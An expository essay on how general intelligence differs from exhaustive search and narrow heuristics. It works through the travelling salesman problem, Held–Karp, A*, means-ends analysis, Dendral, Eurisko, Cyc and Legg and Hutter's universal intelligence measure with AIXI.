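# What Separates General Intelligence from Narrow Heuristics and Brute-Force Search

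## Exhaustive search, heuristics and algorithms: the basic distinctions

General intelligence is a system's ability to do well at many kinds of task, including ones nobody prepared it for. The term has no agreed definition, but computer scientists usually explain it by contrast with narrow systems, which do well only at the tasks they were built or trained for. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies faster than any person but cannot do other kinds of task, such as planning a holiday.

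Machines solve many problems that people find hard. A program may try every possible answer, follow a rule of thumb, or carry out a method that someone devised for one kind of problem. It is far from obvious that any of these amounts to the ability that person used to devise the method. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy disagree about what that ability is, whether it is a single thing, and whether enough computation could replace it.

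The travelling salesman problem illustrates most of the terms used in this section. Given a list of cities and the distance between each pair, the task is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city once. Suppose there are 20 cities.

### Trying every tour

The search space of a problem is the set of all its candidate solutions, which in this case are the possible round trips. Since a round trip can start at any city, we can fix the starting city without losing any trips. That leaves 19 choices for the next stop, 18 for the one after, and so on, giving 19 × 18 × … × 1 = 19! orders. If distances are the same in both directions, this counts each round trip twice, so the search space contains 19!/2 round trips, about 6.1 × 10^16.

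Exhaustive search, or brute force, checks every candidate in turn, without any indication of which are promising, and keeps the best one found so far. A computer that measured a billion tours a second would take just under two years to solve the travelling salesman problem for 20 cities, about 39 years for 21 cities, and about ten million years for 25.

Growth is exponential when each added element multiplies the work by a fixed factor, such as two. The number of tours grows even faster because the factor itself rises. The 21st city multiplies the count by 20, and the 22nd multiplies it by 21. Better hardware therefore helps little. A machine a thousand times faster, running for the same two years, could handle 22 cities instead of 20.

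Exhaustive search also needs some way to judge the candidates. A verifier is a procedure that quickly checks whether a proposed solution is correct, and whether the travelling salesman problem has one depends on how the problem is posed. If the task is to find a tour under 3,000 kilometres, twenty additions are enough to check a proposed tour. If the task is to find the shortest tour, the same additions give only the tour's length, which doesn't show whether some unexamined tour is shorter. Nobody has found a quick way to check this that works for every set of cities. In many other problems too, a program with a good verifier can generate huge numbers of guesses and keep those that pass, even if the typical guess is poor. Without a verifier, there has to be some other reason to trust the answer.

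### The nearest-neighbour rule

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that reduces the search and usually works, but isn't guaranteed to. *The Traveling Salesman Problem* (Johnson and McGeoch, 1995), a survey of practical methods, describes perhaps the most natural heuristic for this problem. The traveller starts in any city, always goes to the closest city not yet visited, and returns to the starting city at the end. The number of steps grows only with the square of the number of cities, so 20 cities take about 400 steps, which a modern computer finishes in less than a millionth of a second.

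The rule can fail even with four towns on a straight road. Suppose the second town is 2 km east of home, the third is 8 km east and the fourth is 3 km west. Following the rule, the traveller first goes 2 km east. The western town is now 5 km away and the far eastern one 6 km, so the traveller goes back west, then drives 11 km to the eastern end and 8 km home, for a total of 26 km. Going to one end of the road, then the other, then home takes only 22 km. The rule picked the shortest available leg at each step, but the short early legs made a long one necessary later.

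On a map, the direct way between two cities is never longer than a detour through a third, a condition called the triangle inequality. For that case, Johnson and McGeoch give a limit on how many times longer than the shortest tour the nearest-neighbour rule's tour can be. The limit rises slowly with the number of cities. For 20 cities, the rule's tour is at most three times as long as the shortest, which is a weak guarantee. If the "distances" are arbitrary numbers, such as air fares, even that guarantee disappears. Gutin (2001), in *Traveling Salesman Should not be Greedy*, proved that for any number of cities there is a table of distances on which the rule returns the worst tour of all. Gutin also reports that in experiments the rule does acceptably on map-like distances and very poorly on general ones.

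Better heuristics exist. According to Johnson and McGeoch, the best rules for building a tour from scratch typically come within 10 to 15 percent of the shortest length. 3-Opt, which repeatedly replaces up to three legs of a finished tour whenever that shortens it, comes within 3 to 4 percent. The more elaborate Lin–Kernighan method comes within 1 to 2 percent. They warn that the traveling salesman problem may be unusually well suited to such methods, since rules that build a solution piece by piece perform poorly on many other problems of the same general type.

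### The Held–Karp algorithm

An algorithm is any procedure definite enough for a machine to carry out step by step. In this broad sense, exhaustive search and the nearest-neighbour rule are both algorithms. An exact algorithm always returns a best solution. Exhaustive search is exact, and so is a far faster method, usually called Held–Karp, which Richard Bellman published in 1962 and Michael Held and Richard Karp published independently the same year.

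The method relies on the fact that the cities at the beginning of the best tour must themselves be in the best possible order, since otherwise reordering them would improve the whole tour (Dallant and Kozma, 2026, *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems*). Suppose a traveller leaves city A, passes through B and C in some order, and arrives at D. The two possible routes are A–B–C–D and A–C–B–D. Whatever comes after D has the same length in both cases, so the longer route can never be part of the shortest tour. The other 16 cities can follow D in 16! orders, so this single comparison rules out about 21 trillion tours without examining any of them.

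Held–Karp applies this step systematically. Let T(S, c) be the length of the shortest path that starts at the home city, visits every city in the set S exactly once and ends at city c. Let d(c′, c) be the distance from c′ to c. Then

T(S, c) = the minimum, over every possible second-to-last city c′, of T(S without c, c′) + d(c′, c).

The algorithm fills a table with these values, working from small sets to large ones so that each step already has the numbers it needs on the right-hand side. At the end it adds the leg home to each path through all the cities and takes the smallest total. With n cities there are at most n·2^n entries, and each takes up to n steps, so the work is on the order of n²·2^n. For 20 cities that is 20² × 2^20, or about 4.2 × 10^8 steps, which takes less than half a second at a billion steps a second. The mathematical argument guarantees that the result is the shortest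 tour, which no quick check could confirm.

The table below assumes a machine that measures a billion tours, or takes a billion steps, every second.

| Method | 20 cities | 25 cities | 30 cities | Shortest tour guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 6.1 × 10^16 tours, about 2 years | 3.1 × 10^23 tours, about 10 million years | 4.4 × 10^30 tours, about 140 trillion years | Yes |
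| Held–Karp | 4.2 × 10^8 steps, 0.4 seconds | 2.1 × 10^10 steps, 21 seconds | 9.7 × 10^11 steps, 16 minutes | Yes |
| Nearest neighbour | 400 steps | 625 steps | 900 steps | No |

Held–Karp still takes exponential time, but its running time grows more slowly than that of exhaustive search. It also needs a lot of memory. Thirty cities can require about 32 billion table entries, and Dallant and Kozma regard exponential memory as a greater practical obstacle than exponential time. According to an annotated bibliography from the University of Waterloo, Held and Karp's program solved 13-city cases on an IBM 7090 in 1962, and Bellman had put the limit of the period's machines at 17 cities.

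No one has lowered the rate for the general problem on ordinary computers in 64 years. In *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More*, Miyamoto (2026) notes that no algorithm for this case has an exponential running time with a base below 2, although several for special cases do, and gives a quantum algorithm with a base of about 1.71. Yet people solve much larger instances exactly. Records collected at the University of Waterloo run from 49 cities in 1954 to 85,900 points in 2006. The programs behind the later records exploit features of each instance, and their running time is hard to predict. Johnson and McGeoch mention a 7,397-city case that took three to four years of computer time.

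### Priors and narrowness

These methods differ largely in what their designers put into them. A prior is whatever a system assumes or knows before it meets the task. Exhaustive search has almost no priors, since it needs only a list of candidates and a way to measure them. The nearest-neighbour rule is based on the assumption that short steps add up to short tours, which holds fairly well on maps and can fail completely on Gutin's tables. Held–Karp has a firmer basis, because a tour's length is the sum of its legs and no leg's length depends on the order of the earlier stops. If tours were instead compared by fare, and visiting Lyon before Geneva halved the fare from Geneva to Turin, the recurrence above could discard the best tour. Exhaustive search would still find it, but would take impractically long.

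Exhaustive search gives up speed for wide applicability. It works on any problem with a finite list of candidates because it doesn't use the special features of any particular problem. But a program that uses this method to list round trips can do only that, and all three programs in the table are narrow systems. None could schedule a hospital's nurses or translate a letter, even on faster processors.

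Large programs can be narrow too. In the 1980s, the Digital Equipment Corporation configured its customers' computer orders with XCON, an expert system. Engineers build such systems from rules they learn from human specialists. XCON saved the company 25 million dollars a year, according to the website A History of AI. But expert systems were brittle outside their own domains, and XCON came to need 59 technical staff, who still could not keep its rules up to date as the product line changed.

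### The inventor of the method

Researchers have used the ideas in Held–Karp much more widely than the program itself. They have applied the same table-filling technique to scheduling, reconstructing long strings from overlapping fragments, and analysing networks. In each case a person, not the algorithm, had to recognise that the new problem shared the relevant structure.

The 20-city example leaves one ability unnamed. Held and Karp saw a regularity in a space too large to search exhaustively, turned that regularity into a procedure, and could then work on something unrelated. What should we call this ability, and how would we measure it?

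For most of the history of this question, people were the only candidates for general intelligence. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Advances in LLM-Assisted Combinatorial Optimization* that work on combinatorial problems still relies heavily on solvers that experts design and tune by hand. But general-purpose AI models have started to do some of this design. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) asked language models for algorithms for three classes of problem: managing inventory, controlling queues and choosing which products to offer. For each class, the models received a plain description and broad ranges for the parameters. The strongest model's algorithms, fixed before it saw any test case, matched or beat the best existing method on almost all of them. Because these problems are well studied and have a large published literature, the result is better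 evidence of competent design across several fields than of invention from nothing.

People and AI can also share the work of developing an algorithm. *Exact Capacitated Vehicle Routing in Base-Two Exponential Time* (2026) presents an exact algorithm for a relative of the travelling salesman problem, in which vans with limited loads serve a set of customers. Its author supplied the original idea, directed the work, and used OpenAI's Codex to help develop the algorithm and check the proofs.

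A more dramatic case is 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part conditions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had found an algorithm for 3-SAT that refutes the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard the problem is. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch.

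A program can run by brute force even if discovering it took insight, and the 3-SAT algorithm is an example. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated the input size at which the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. For the version that achieves the main result, that size is 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. On every input that a real machine could hold, this version therefore tries every possibility. Its ingenuity is in how the work grows on inputs larger than that.

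### Why the definition matters

People who agree on all of these facts can still disagree about which methods display intelligence. People also change their standards once a system works. A History of AI quotes an old saying among researchers, "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", and people reacted to chess programs in much the same way.

The answer matters because a definition implies a prediction about what more of the same would achieve. If a machine succeeds through speed, the arithmetic above applies, and a thousandfold increase lets exhaustive search handle two more cities. If it succeeds by finding regularities like those Held and Karp found, an increase might make it possible to solve problems that now look hopeless, or might run into limits that no regularity can remove.

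Five positions have shaped the debate. The first is that intelligence is selective search, which uses knowledge to pick out the few candidates worth examining. In the second, it is expected success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. In the third, it is the power to bring about improbably good outcomes, divided by the resources spent on them. In the fourth, it is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors and experience. The fifth is that there is no single general ability, and that what people call general intelligence is a collection of specialised tools.

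## Intelligence as selective search guided by knowledge

The view that intelligence is selective search grew out of the first programs that proved theorems and played chess. Newell and Simon gave the best-known statement of this view in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They had spent twenty years building such programs and comparing them with people who thought aloud while solving problems.

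Newell and Simon's heuristic search hypothesis is that a system solves a problem by generating symbol structures, such as equations or board positions, and modifying them until one of them is a solution. Stating a problem requires a test that recognises solutions and a generator that produces candidates. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. A system with limited processing power therefore has to choose what to try next. For Newell and Simon, intelligence lies in this choice, and a more intelligent system tends to find solutions earlier.

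They illustrate this with the equation AX + B = CX + D. One generator could produce numbers and substitute each for X until one fits. A better one compares the equation with the form a solution must have, X = something, and removes the differences. It subtracts CX from both sides, then B, then divides by (A − C). Each step leaves the solution unchanged and brings the equation closer to the required form, so the method never takes a wrong step.

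The amount of search therefore does not measure intelligence. Chess programs of the 1970s sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. On this account, a task is a problem because of how much search it would take to solve without intelligence.

The account also implies that intelligence depends on the problem as well as the solver. Solutions must be distributed in some pattern that the system can detect and use. If they are scattered at random, no system can do better than another except by luck.

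### Means-ends analysis on the Tower of Hanoi

In about 1957 Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw tried to separate the method in the algebra example from any particular subject. Their General Problem Solver, or GPS, used means-ends analysis. The program compared the present situation with the goal, picked the most important difference, and looked for an action that would remove it. If something prevented that action, the program made removing the obstacle a new goal and applied the same procedure to it.

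The Tower of Hanoi illustrates the procedure. Three discs are stacked on the left-hand peg, with the largest at the bottom, and the player must move them all to the right-hand peg. The player may move only one disc at a time and may not place a disc on a smaller one.

The most important difference is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. It cannot move until the other two are out of the way on the middle peg, so moving them there becomes the goal. The medium disc can't go to the middle until the small one is on the right, so moving the small disc to the right becomes the next goal. Nothing prevents that move, so the program can start.

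| Move | Disc | From | To | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | Left | Right | Frees the medium disc |
| 2 | Medium | Left | Middle | Uncovers the large disc |
| 3 | Small | Right | Middle | Clears the right-hand peg |
| 4 | Large | Left | Right | Removes the most important difference |
| 5 | Small | Middle | Left | Frees the medium disc again |
| 6 | Medium | Middle | Right | Removes the next difference |
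| 7 | Small | Left | Right | Removes the last difference |

The program solves the three-disc Tower of Hanoi in seven moves, the minimum, passing through only eight of the 27 legal arrangements. With 20 discs, there are about 3.5 billion arrangements. Means-ends analysis still avoids every wrong move, but even the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

Much of this success depends on how people ranked the differences. If the program dealt with the smallest disc first, it would keep undoing its own work and take 13 moves instead of seven. GPS's procedure was general, but for each new puzzle somebody had to describe the situations, the actions and the differences that mattered.

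### A* and admissible heuristics

Means-ends analysis helps to choose a direction. A search program must also decide which of its partial solutions to extend next, and best-first search extends the one that looks closest to the goal. In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published an algorithm called A* that turns "looks closest" into a number. For every place n that the search has reached, it calculates

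f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

Here g(n) is the cost of the lowest-cost route found so far from the start to n. The heuristic, h(n), estimates the cost from n to the goal, so f(n) estimates the cost of the whole route through n. A* always continues from the place with the lowest f and stops when that place is the goal.

Suppose a driver can leave home by a 3 km road to village P or a 4 km road to village Q. In a straight line, the destination is 9 km from P and 5 km from Q. If h is the straight-line distance, f(P) = 3 + 9 = 12 and f(Q) = 4 + 5 = 9, so A* tries Q first. The only road onward from Q reaches the destination after 7 km, for a total of 11 km. That is below P's 12, so the search ends without examining the roads beyond P. No road is shorter than a straight line, so every route through P must be at least 12 km long.

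A heuristic h is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost. On any finite map, an admissible h guarantees that A* returns a lowest-cost route. To see why, suppose A* were about to return a higher-cost route. Some place on a lowest-cost route would still be waiting to be extended, and A* would already have found a lowest-cost way to reach it. Since h does not overestimate, the place's f could not exceed that route's cost, so A* would have extended it first.

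An overestimate removes the guarantee. If h(Q) were 9 instead of 5, f(Q) would be 13 and A* would start with P. If a 9.5 km road led from P to the destination, A* would return the 12.5 km route through P instead of the 11 km one.

A* generally searches more selectively, examining fewer places, when its admissible estimate h is closer to the true value. If h is zero everywhere, A* still finds an optimal route, but it spreads out from the start in all directions. A perfect h would allow it to go straight to the goal.

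### Heuristics from relaxed problems

In the driving example, a person supplied the fact that roads are never shorter than straight lines. A program can sometimes produce such a heuristic itself. johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a method called problem relaxation. The program ignores some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution as a guide to the original. For example, the shortest path through a maze without walls is a straight line, so straight-line distance can guide a search of the real maze.

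Relaxation produces admissible heuristics because dropping a constraint allows new solutions and excludes none. The best solution to the original problem still solves the relaxed one, so the relaxed problem's best solution must be at least as good.

The eight-puzzle shows how a program can derive heuristics by deleting conditions from a written rule, without any understanding of puzzles. Eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one empty square, and the aim is to put them in order. A tile may move from square x to square y if y is next to x and y is empty. Without the second condition, tiles can slide over one another, and the number of moves needed is the sum of the tiles' distances from their proper squares. Without either condition, any tile can move directly to its proper square, so the number of moves needed is the number of misplaced tiles. Both numbers are admissible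 heuristics for the real puzzle, and the first is the better guide because it is never smaller than the second.

The travelling salesman problem has useful relaxations too. Removing one leg from a round trip leaves a path that joins all the cities. If we accept any network of roads that joins them, not just a path, a program can find the shortest network for thousands of cities in moments. That network is never longer than the shortest round trip.

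Relaxation is this account's best candidate for a general way to make narrow tools. As johnswentworth points out, straight-line distance doesn't help with moderating an online debate, but the procedure behind it isn't limited to maps. The difficulty is choosing which constraints to drop. Dropping too few may leave the problem as hard as the original, while dropping too many makes the estimate almost useless. Leon Lang, a commenter on the post, doubts that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction at all, since a solver must already know how to divide the problem into suitable parts.

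### General-purpose search in trained systems

Programmers wrote GPS and A* by hand. Modern AI systems get their abilities from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the system performs well. Could training produce a general search procedure that no one designed?

johnswentworth argues that it probably would. By general-purpose search, he means a process that takes in any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for achieving it. It need not generate whole plans and discard the bad ones. A person planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a free hour, because time is scarce, and leaves the choice of store for later, because there are many stores. That rules out most plans without considering any of them individually.

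The argument starts from the claim that training favours compact solutions. If a solution uses few of the parameters, the rest can take almost any value, so more parameter settings implement that solution and training is more likely to find one. A system that faces varied problems could learn a separate method for each, but one reusable search procedure would be more compact. Search also breaks problems into smaller problems of the same kind. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle may include a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a procedure that accepts any destination can find both. Different goals can also share heuristics, because the heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone short of time benefits from looking for gaps in their schedule first, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday.

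Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that training does not select for inner search, replied that the point about relaxation had made him substantially more inclined to expect it. He still rejected the claim about compactness. He argued that the usual training methods favour solutions with small parameter values, which is different from favouring ones with short descriptions. If most parameters were free to vary, he wrote, engineers should have been able to shrink the language model GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but performance dropped sharply after a reduction of about half. Lucius Bushnaq answered that the two kinds of simplicity may be mathematically related, and that the argument never implied a tenfold reduction.

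Vendrov also objected that reusing a procedure on subproblems helps only networks that feed their results back into themselves, and that transformers, the design behind most language models, did not do this. The objection is somewhat weaker now because many transformers write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each word they write becomes input for the next. The other disagreement remains open. The discussion is about what training ought to favour, so it includes no observation of such a procedure inside a large trained network.

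### The knowledge principle

Others who saw intelligence as selective search thought general procedures contributed little to it. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, define intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what appears to observers to be an immense search space. Their knowledge principle is that a system performs a difficult task well mainly because of what it knows about that subject. General methods alone leave too many candidate solutions. They even suggest that intelligence requires no undiscovered form of reasoning, because reasoning strategies are themselves knowledge.

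Their main example is Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum built with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and others to work out molecular structures from laboratory measurements. For a compound with the formula C20H43N, each added source of information reduced the number of structures to consider.

| Information added | Structures remaining |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
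| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 |

First principles removed only about a sixth of the remaining candidates, while the NMR rules removed all but one of more than a million. With only one candidate left, the order of search no longer matters. However, this comparison somewhat overstates the power of knowledge, because the NMR step added a new measurement of the molecule as well as rules for interpreting it.

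Lenat and Feigenbaum contrast using knowledge with using faster hardware. Searching 43 million candidates at once would take 43 million processors, whereas in 1965 a programmer could ask chemists how they avoided the search. Knowledge may reduce how fast the work grows, as the Held–Karp method does for tours, while extra speed cannot. They allow that enough speed might suffice when the target is fixed, such as beating every human at chess. IBM's Deep Blue took roughly this approach ten years later.

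Lenat and Feigenbaum also acknowledge that specific knowledge makes a system brittle. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles. People in unfamiliar situations fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies with distant subjects. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore propose that a system needs very broad knowledge to cope with the unexpected. On this view, intelligence is general mostly because it draws on a lot of knowledge about many things.

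### Eurisko and Cyc

Lenat had come to this view through two programs meant to make discoveries. AM, from 1976, started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, and rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers. It created new concepts by making small changes to code in the programming language Lisp. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, explains that this worked because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to a useful definition often gave another useful one. The same changes to heuristics almost always produced useless rules. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observes that AM had raised hopes of automated super-mathematicians, but none followed.

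Lenat built Eurisko to discover heuristics as well. He designed a language that split each heuristic into dozens of separate entries, so that small changes would usually produce something meaningful. Eurisko's most famous result came in a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, giving on the order of 10^50 possible designs.

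Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, compared winners with losers, and turned the differences into design rules that restricted its later attempts. One rule was to choose values just short of the extreme. Most entrants in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko won easily with 96 ships, most of them heavily armoured and carrying many small missiles.

Eurisko won with Lenat's help. He added 146 concepts about the game by hand. During 1,300 hours of computing, he looked through the results about every 12 hours, removed rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He credited about 60 percent of the win to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko, and wrote that neither could have won alone. Many of the design rules applied only to that year's version of the game. The victory is good evidence that a program can learn heuristics that narrow a search, but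 weaker evidence that it can do so in any field without help.

Lenat and Feigenbaum later blamed the limits of both programs on how little the programs knew at the start. The remedy was Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand, including facts so obvious that no encyclopedia states them. Lenat (1995) recalled starting it in 1984 with Mary Shepherd, "knowing we had little chance of success". They hoped that once they had entered enough facts, Cyc could learn by reading.

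In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a useful knowledge base would take about 200 person-years, 50 million dollars and a decade. Liu (2025), in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, writes that it actually took 2,000 person-years, 200 million dollars and 40 years to produce 30 million rules, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, quotes a more favorable assessment by the AI researcher Ken Forbus, whose group used Cyc's representations for decades. Forbus credits Cyc with the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning could capture significant parts of common sense.

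Cyc's history is strong evidence against the plan of writing knowledge down by hand until a program can take over, but much weaker evidence against the idea that broad knowledge matters. Language models acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge by training on text, while Lenat and Feigenbaum thought learning from text would work only after people had supplied a large foundation. The models also store most of their knowledge in numerical parameters, although Lenat and Feigenbaum held in 1987 that much of an intelligent system's knowledge must be explicit.

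### Selective over which problems?

On the search account, intelligence is a matter of degree. For a given problem and list of candidates, the fewer candidates a system needs to examine, the more intelligent it is. This is more informative than dividing programs into intelligent and unintelligent ones, and it explains why a fast machine that tries every candidate seems unimpressive.

However, a program can easily be selective on one problem. The nearest-neighbour rule builds only one tour and the algebra program never considers a wrong step, yet both are narrow. Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition also depends on the observer. Once observers know the program's method, the search space no longer looks immense to them, and they have less reason to call the program intelligent.

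The size of the search space also depends on how the problem is described. Newell and Simon discuss whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. A program could try every arrangement, but a person may notice that the missing corners have the same colour, while each domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists. Finding that description is most of the achievement, and Newell and Simon admitted that it might only replace a search through possible solutions with a search through possible descriptions. They called the discovery of good descriptions largely unexplored territory.

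The range of problems is even harder to settle. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky (2008) considers Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition close to his own, success divided by resources, but insists that intelligence must extend across domains. A score for chess alone would give no credit to a player who won by creative means outside the rules. A commenter, referring to the "no free lunch" theorems, asked which domains should count, since they could hardly be all of them. The theorems state that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Newell and Simon make a similar point in their remark about randomly scattered solutions. One method can be better than another only over problems that share some structure.

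Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action", within some limits of speed and complexity. This definition is enough to ask whether a machine can do what people do. It is much less useful for comparing two machines that each surpass people at some tasks and fall short at others, because it does not weight the tasks. A measure that did not depend on people would have to specify a set of problems and assign each one a weight.

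## Intelligence as success across all computable environments

The broadest set of problems on which anyone could test a machine contains every problem that a computer can pose. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, based a measure on that set. They collected definitions of intelligence from experts and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula gives each part of this definition a mathematical counterpart:

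Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. The result, Υ(π), is the universal intelligence of the agent π.

### Agents, environments and weights

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, regardless of how it works inside. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will show heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1. If the coins are fair, the agent does best by always guessing one head. If they are biased, a good agent will eventually detect the bias and change its guess.

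V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. Because the total is limited, rewards must eventually shrink, and an agent that learns slowly generally collects less reward.

An environment is computable if a program could reproduce its behaviour, including the odds of any random events. Chess and the coin game are both computable. Legg and Hutter think the physical world probably is too, because a computer could in principle simulate every law of standard physics.

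K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed computer called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while the record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because it has no pattern that a much shorter program could use.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. Some environments have to count for more than others, since infinitely many equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is preferable. They illustrate it with a typical intelligence test question, in which the test-taker has to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, although the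 formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter regard the preference for the simpler rule as part of intelligence. An agent with that preference scores higher on average when simple environments carry more weight.

The weights depend on the length of an environment's description, not on the difficulty of succeeding in it, so simpler environments are not necessarily easier. A complex environment could give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, and so require no skill.

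### A specialist against a generalist

Suppose there were only three environments. In Levers, one of ten levers always gives a reward. In Lamps, a coloured lamp shows which of ten levers will give a reward this time. The third is chess. The specialist plays perfect chess and can do nothing else. The generalist tries actions, remembers what followed and repeats what worked, so it learns both lever games after some mistakes that lose it some reward, but it never wins at chess. The complexities in the table are invented and much smaller than real ones.

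| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levers | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lamps | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary average | | | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.0002 | 0.075 |

The specialist scores slightly higher on an ordinary average, but the generalist scores about 300 times higher on the weighted sum. Perfect chess adds only 1/4,096 to that sum, and the generalist could gain as much by raising its reward in Levers from 0.5 to 0.502.

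Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on Deep Blue, ranking it below a program that only keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. They are less sure where humans belong on the scale. Much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, so people might not score very high compared with some learning programs.

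### AIXI and the cost of computation

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Hutter had defined it several years earlier, and the measure grew out of that work. Researchers still use both as reference points. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, treats artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as regions of Legg and Hutter's scale, with AIXI at its upper end.

To choose an action, AIXI considers every program that could be its environment and discards those that conflict with what it has observed. It weights each remaining program by 2^(−length), so a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. It then works through every possible sequence of its actions and the environment's responses, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

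There are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, which is roughly the length of a dozen typed characters. With ten possible actions and two possible responses per turn, looking 20 turns ahead means considering about 10^26 futures. AIXI has no limit on program length, so even these numbers far understate the computation it requires. No computer could run it exactly, however fast, because some programs run forever without producing anything and no general method can identify all of them.

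AIXI is therefore an exhaustive search. It gives simpler programs more weight, but it still has to examine them all. Newell and Simon would call a system more intelligent if it found the solution after examining fewer candidates. Legg and Hutter's definition counts only how well an agent does, so AIXI gets the highest score despite searching by brute force. An agent that reached the same actions through insight would get the same score, and one that did slightly worse with a trillionth of the work would get a lower score.

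Computation doesn't lower an agent's score, but trial and error in the environment does, because an agent that finds the right lever by pulling all ten in turn loses reward on the wrong ones. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this separation of data efficiency from computation time one of the theory's key insights. One example is RSA, an encryption method that an eavesdropper can break by finding the two prime factors of a very large number. The factors follow from the public key, so AIXI has very little to learn from experience. It can decrypt messages after a few turns, even if the calculation between turns would take an ordinary computer longer than the age of the universe.

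Hutter also argues that unlimited computation would not make AI trivial. It would make playing perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because nobody has defined precisely what a program should search for when it drives. Hutter proposes AIXI as that definition.

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of the score. They argue that if limits on computing are unavoidable, every real agent's performance already reflects them. If some discovery removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

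That defence is reasonable if the aim is to rank finished machines by what they can do, but it is less helpful for explaining what Held and Karp contributed. The agent and the environment take turns, so the agent can calculate for as long as it needs without losing reward. A machine that measured every tour of 20 cities would earn the same reward as one that ran the Held–Karp algorithm. To tell them apart, a measure would have to count computation, for instance by dividing success by the resources used.

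### Levin search and AIXItl

Some search procedures do take time into account. The computer scientist Leonid Levin published one in 1973 for problems whose answers can be checked quickly. Hutter (2002) explains how it works in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives each a share of the time equal to 2^(−length), and stops when one produces an answer that passes the check. In a simple variant, the first program gets every second step, the second gets every second step of those left over, and so on, so the programs run in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.

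If a program of l bits can find and check a solution in time T, Levin search needs at most 2^l · T. The factor 2^l does not depend on the size of the problem. On 3-SAT formulas that have a solution, Levin search, published in 1973, is therefore slower than any other algorithm by at most a constant factor, even an algorithm based on discoveries made in 2026. But nobody could have benefited from this guarantee, because the factor is too large. If the right program is 12 characters (96 bits) long and takes one second, Levin search could take 2^96 seconds, about 2.5 × 10^21 years.

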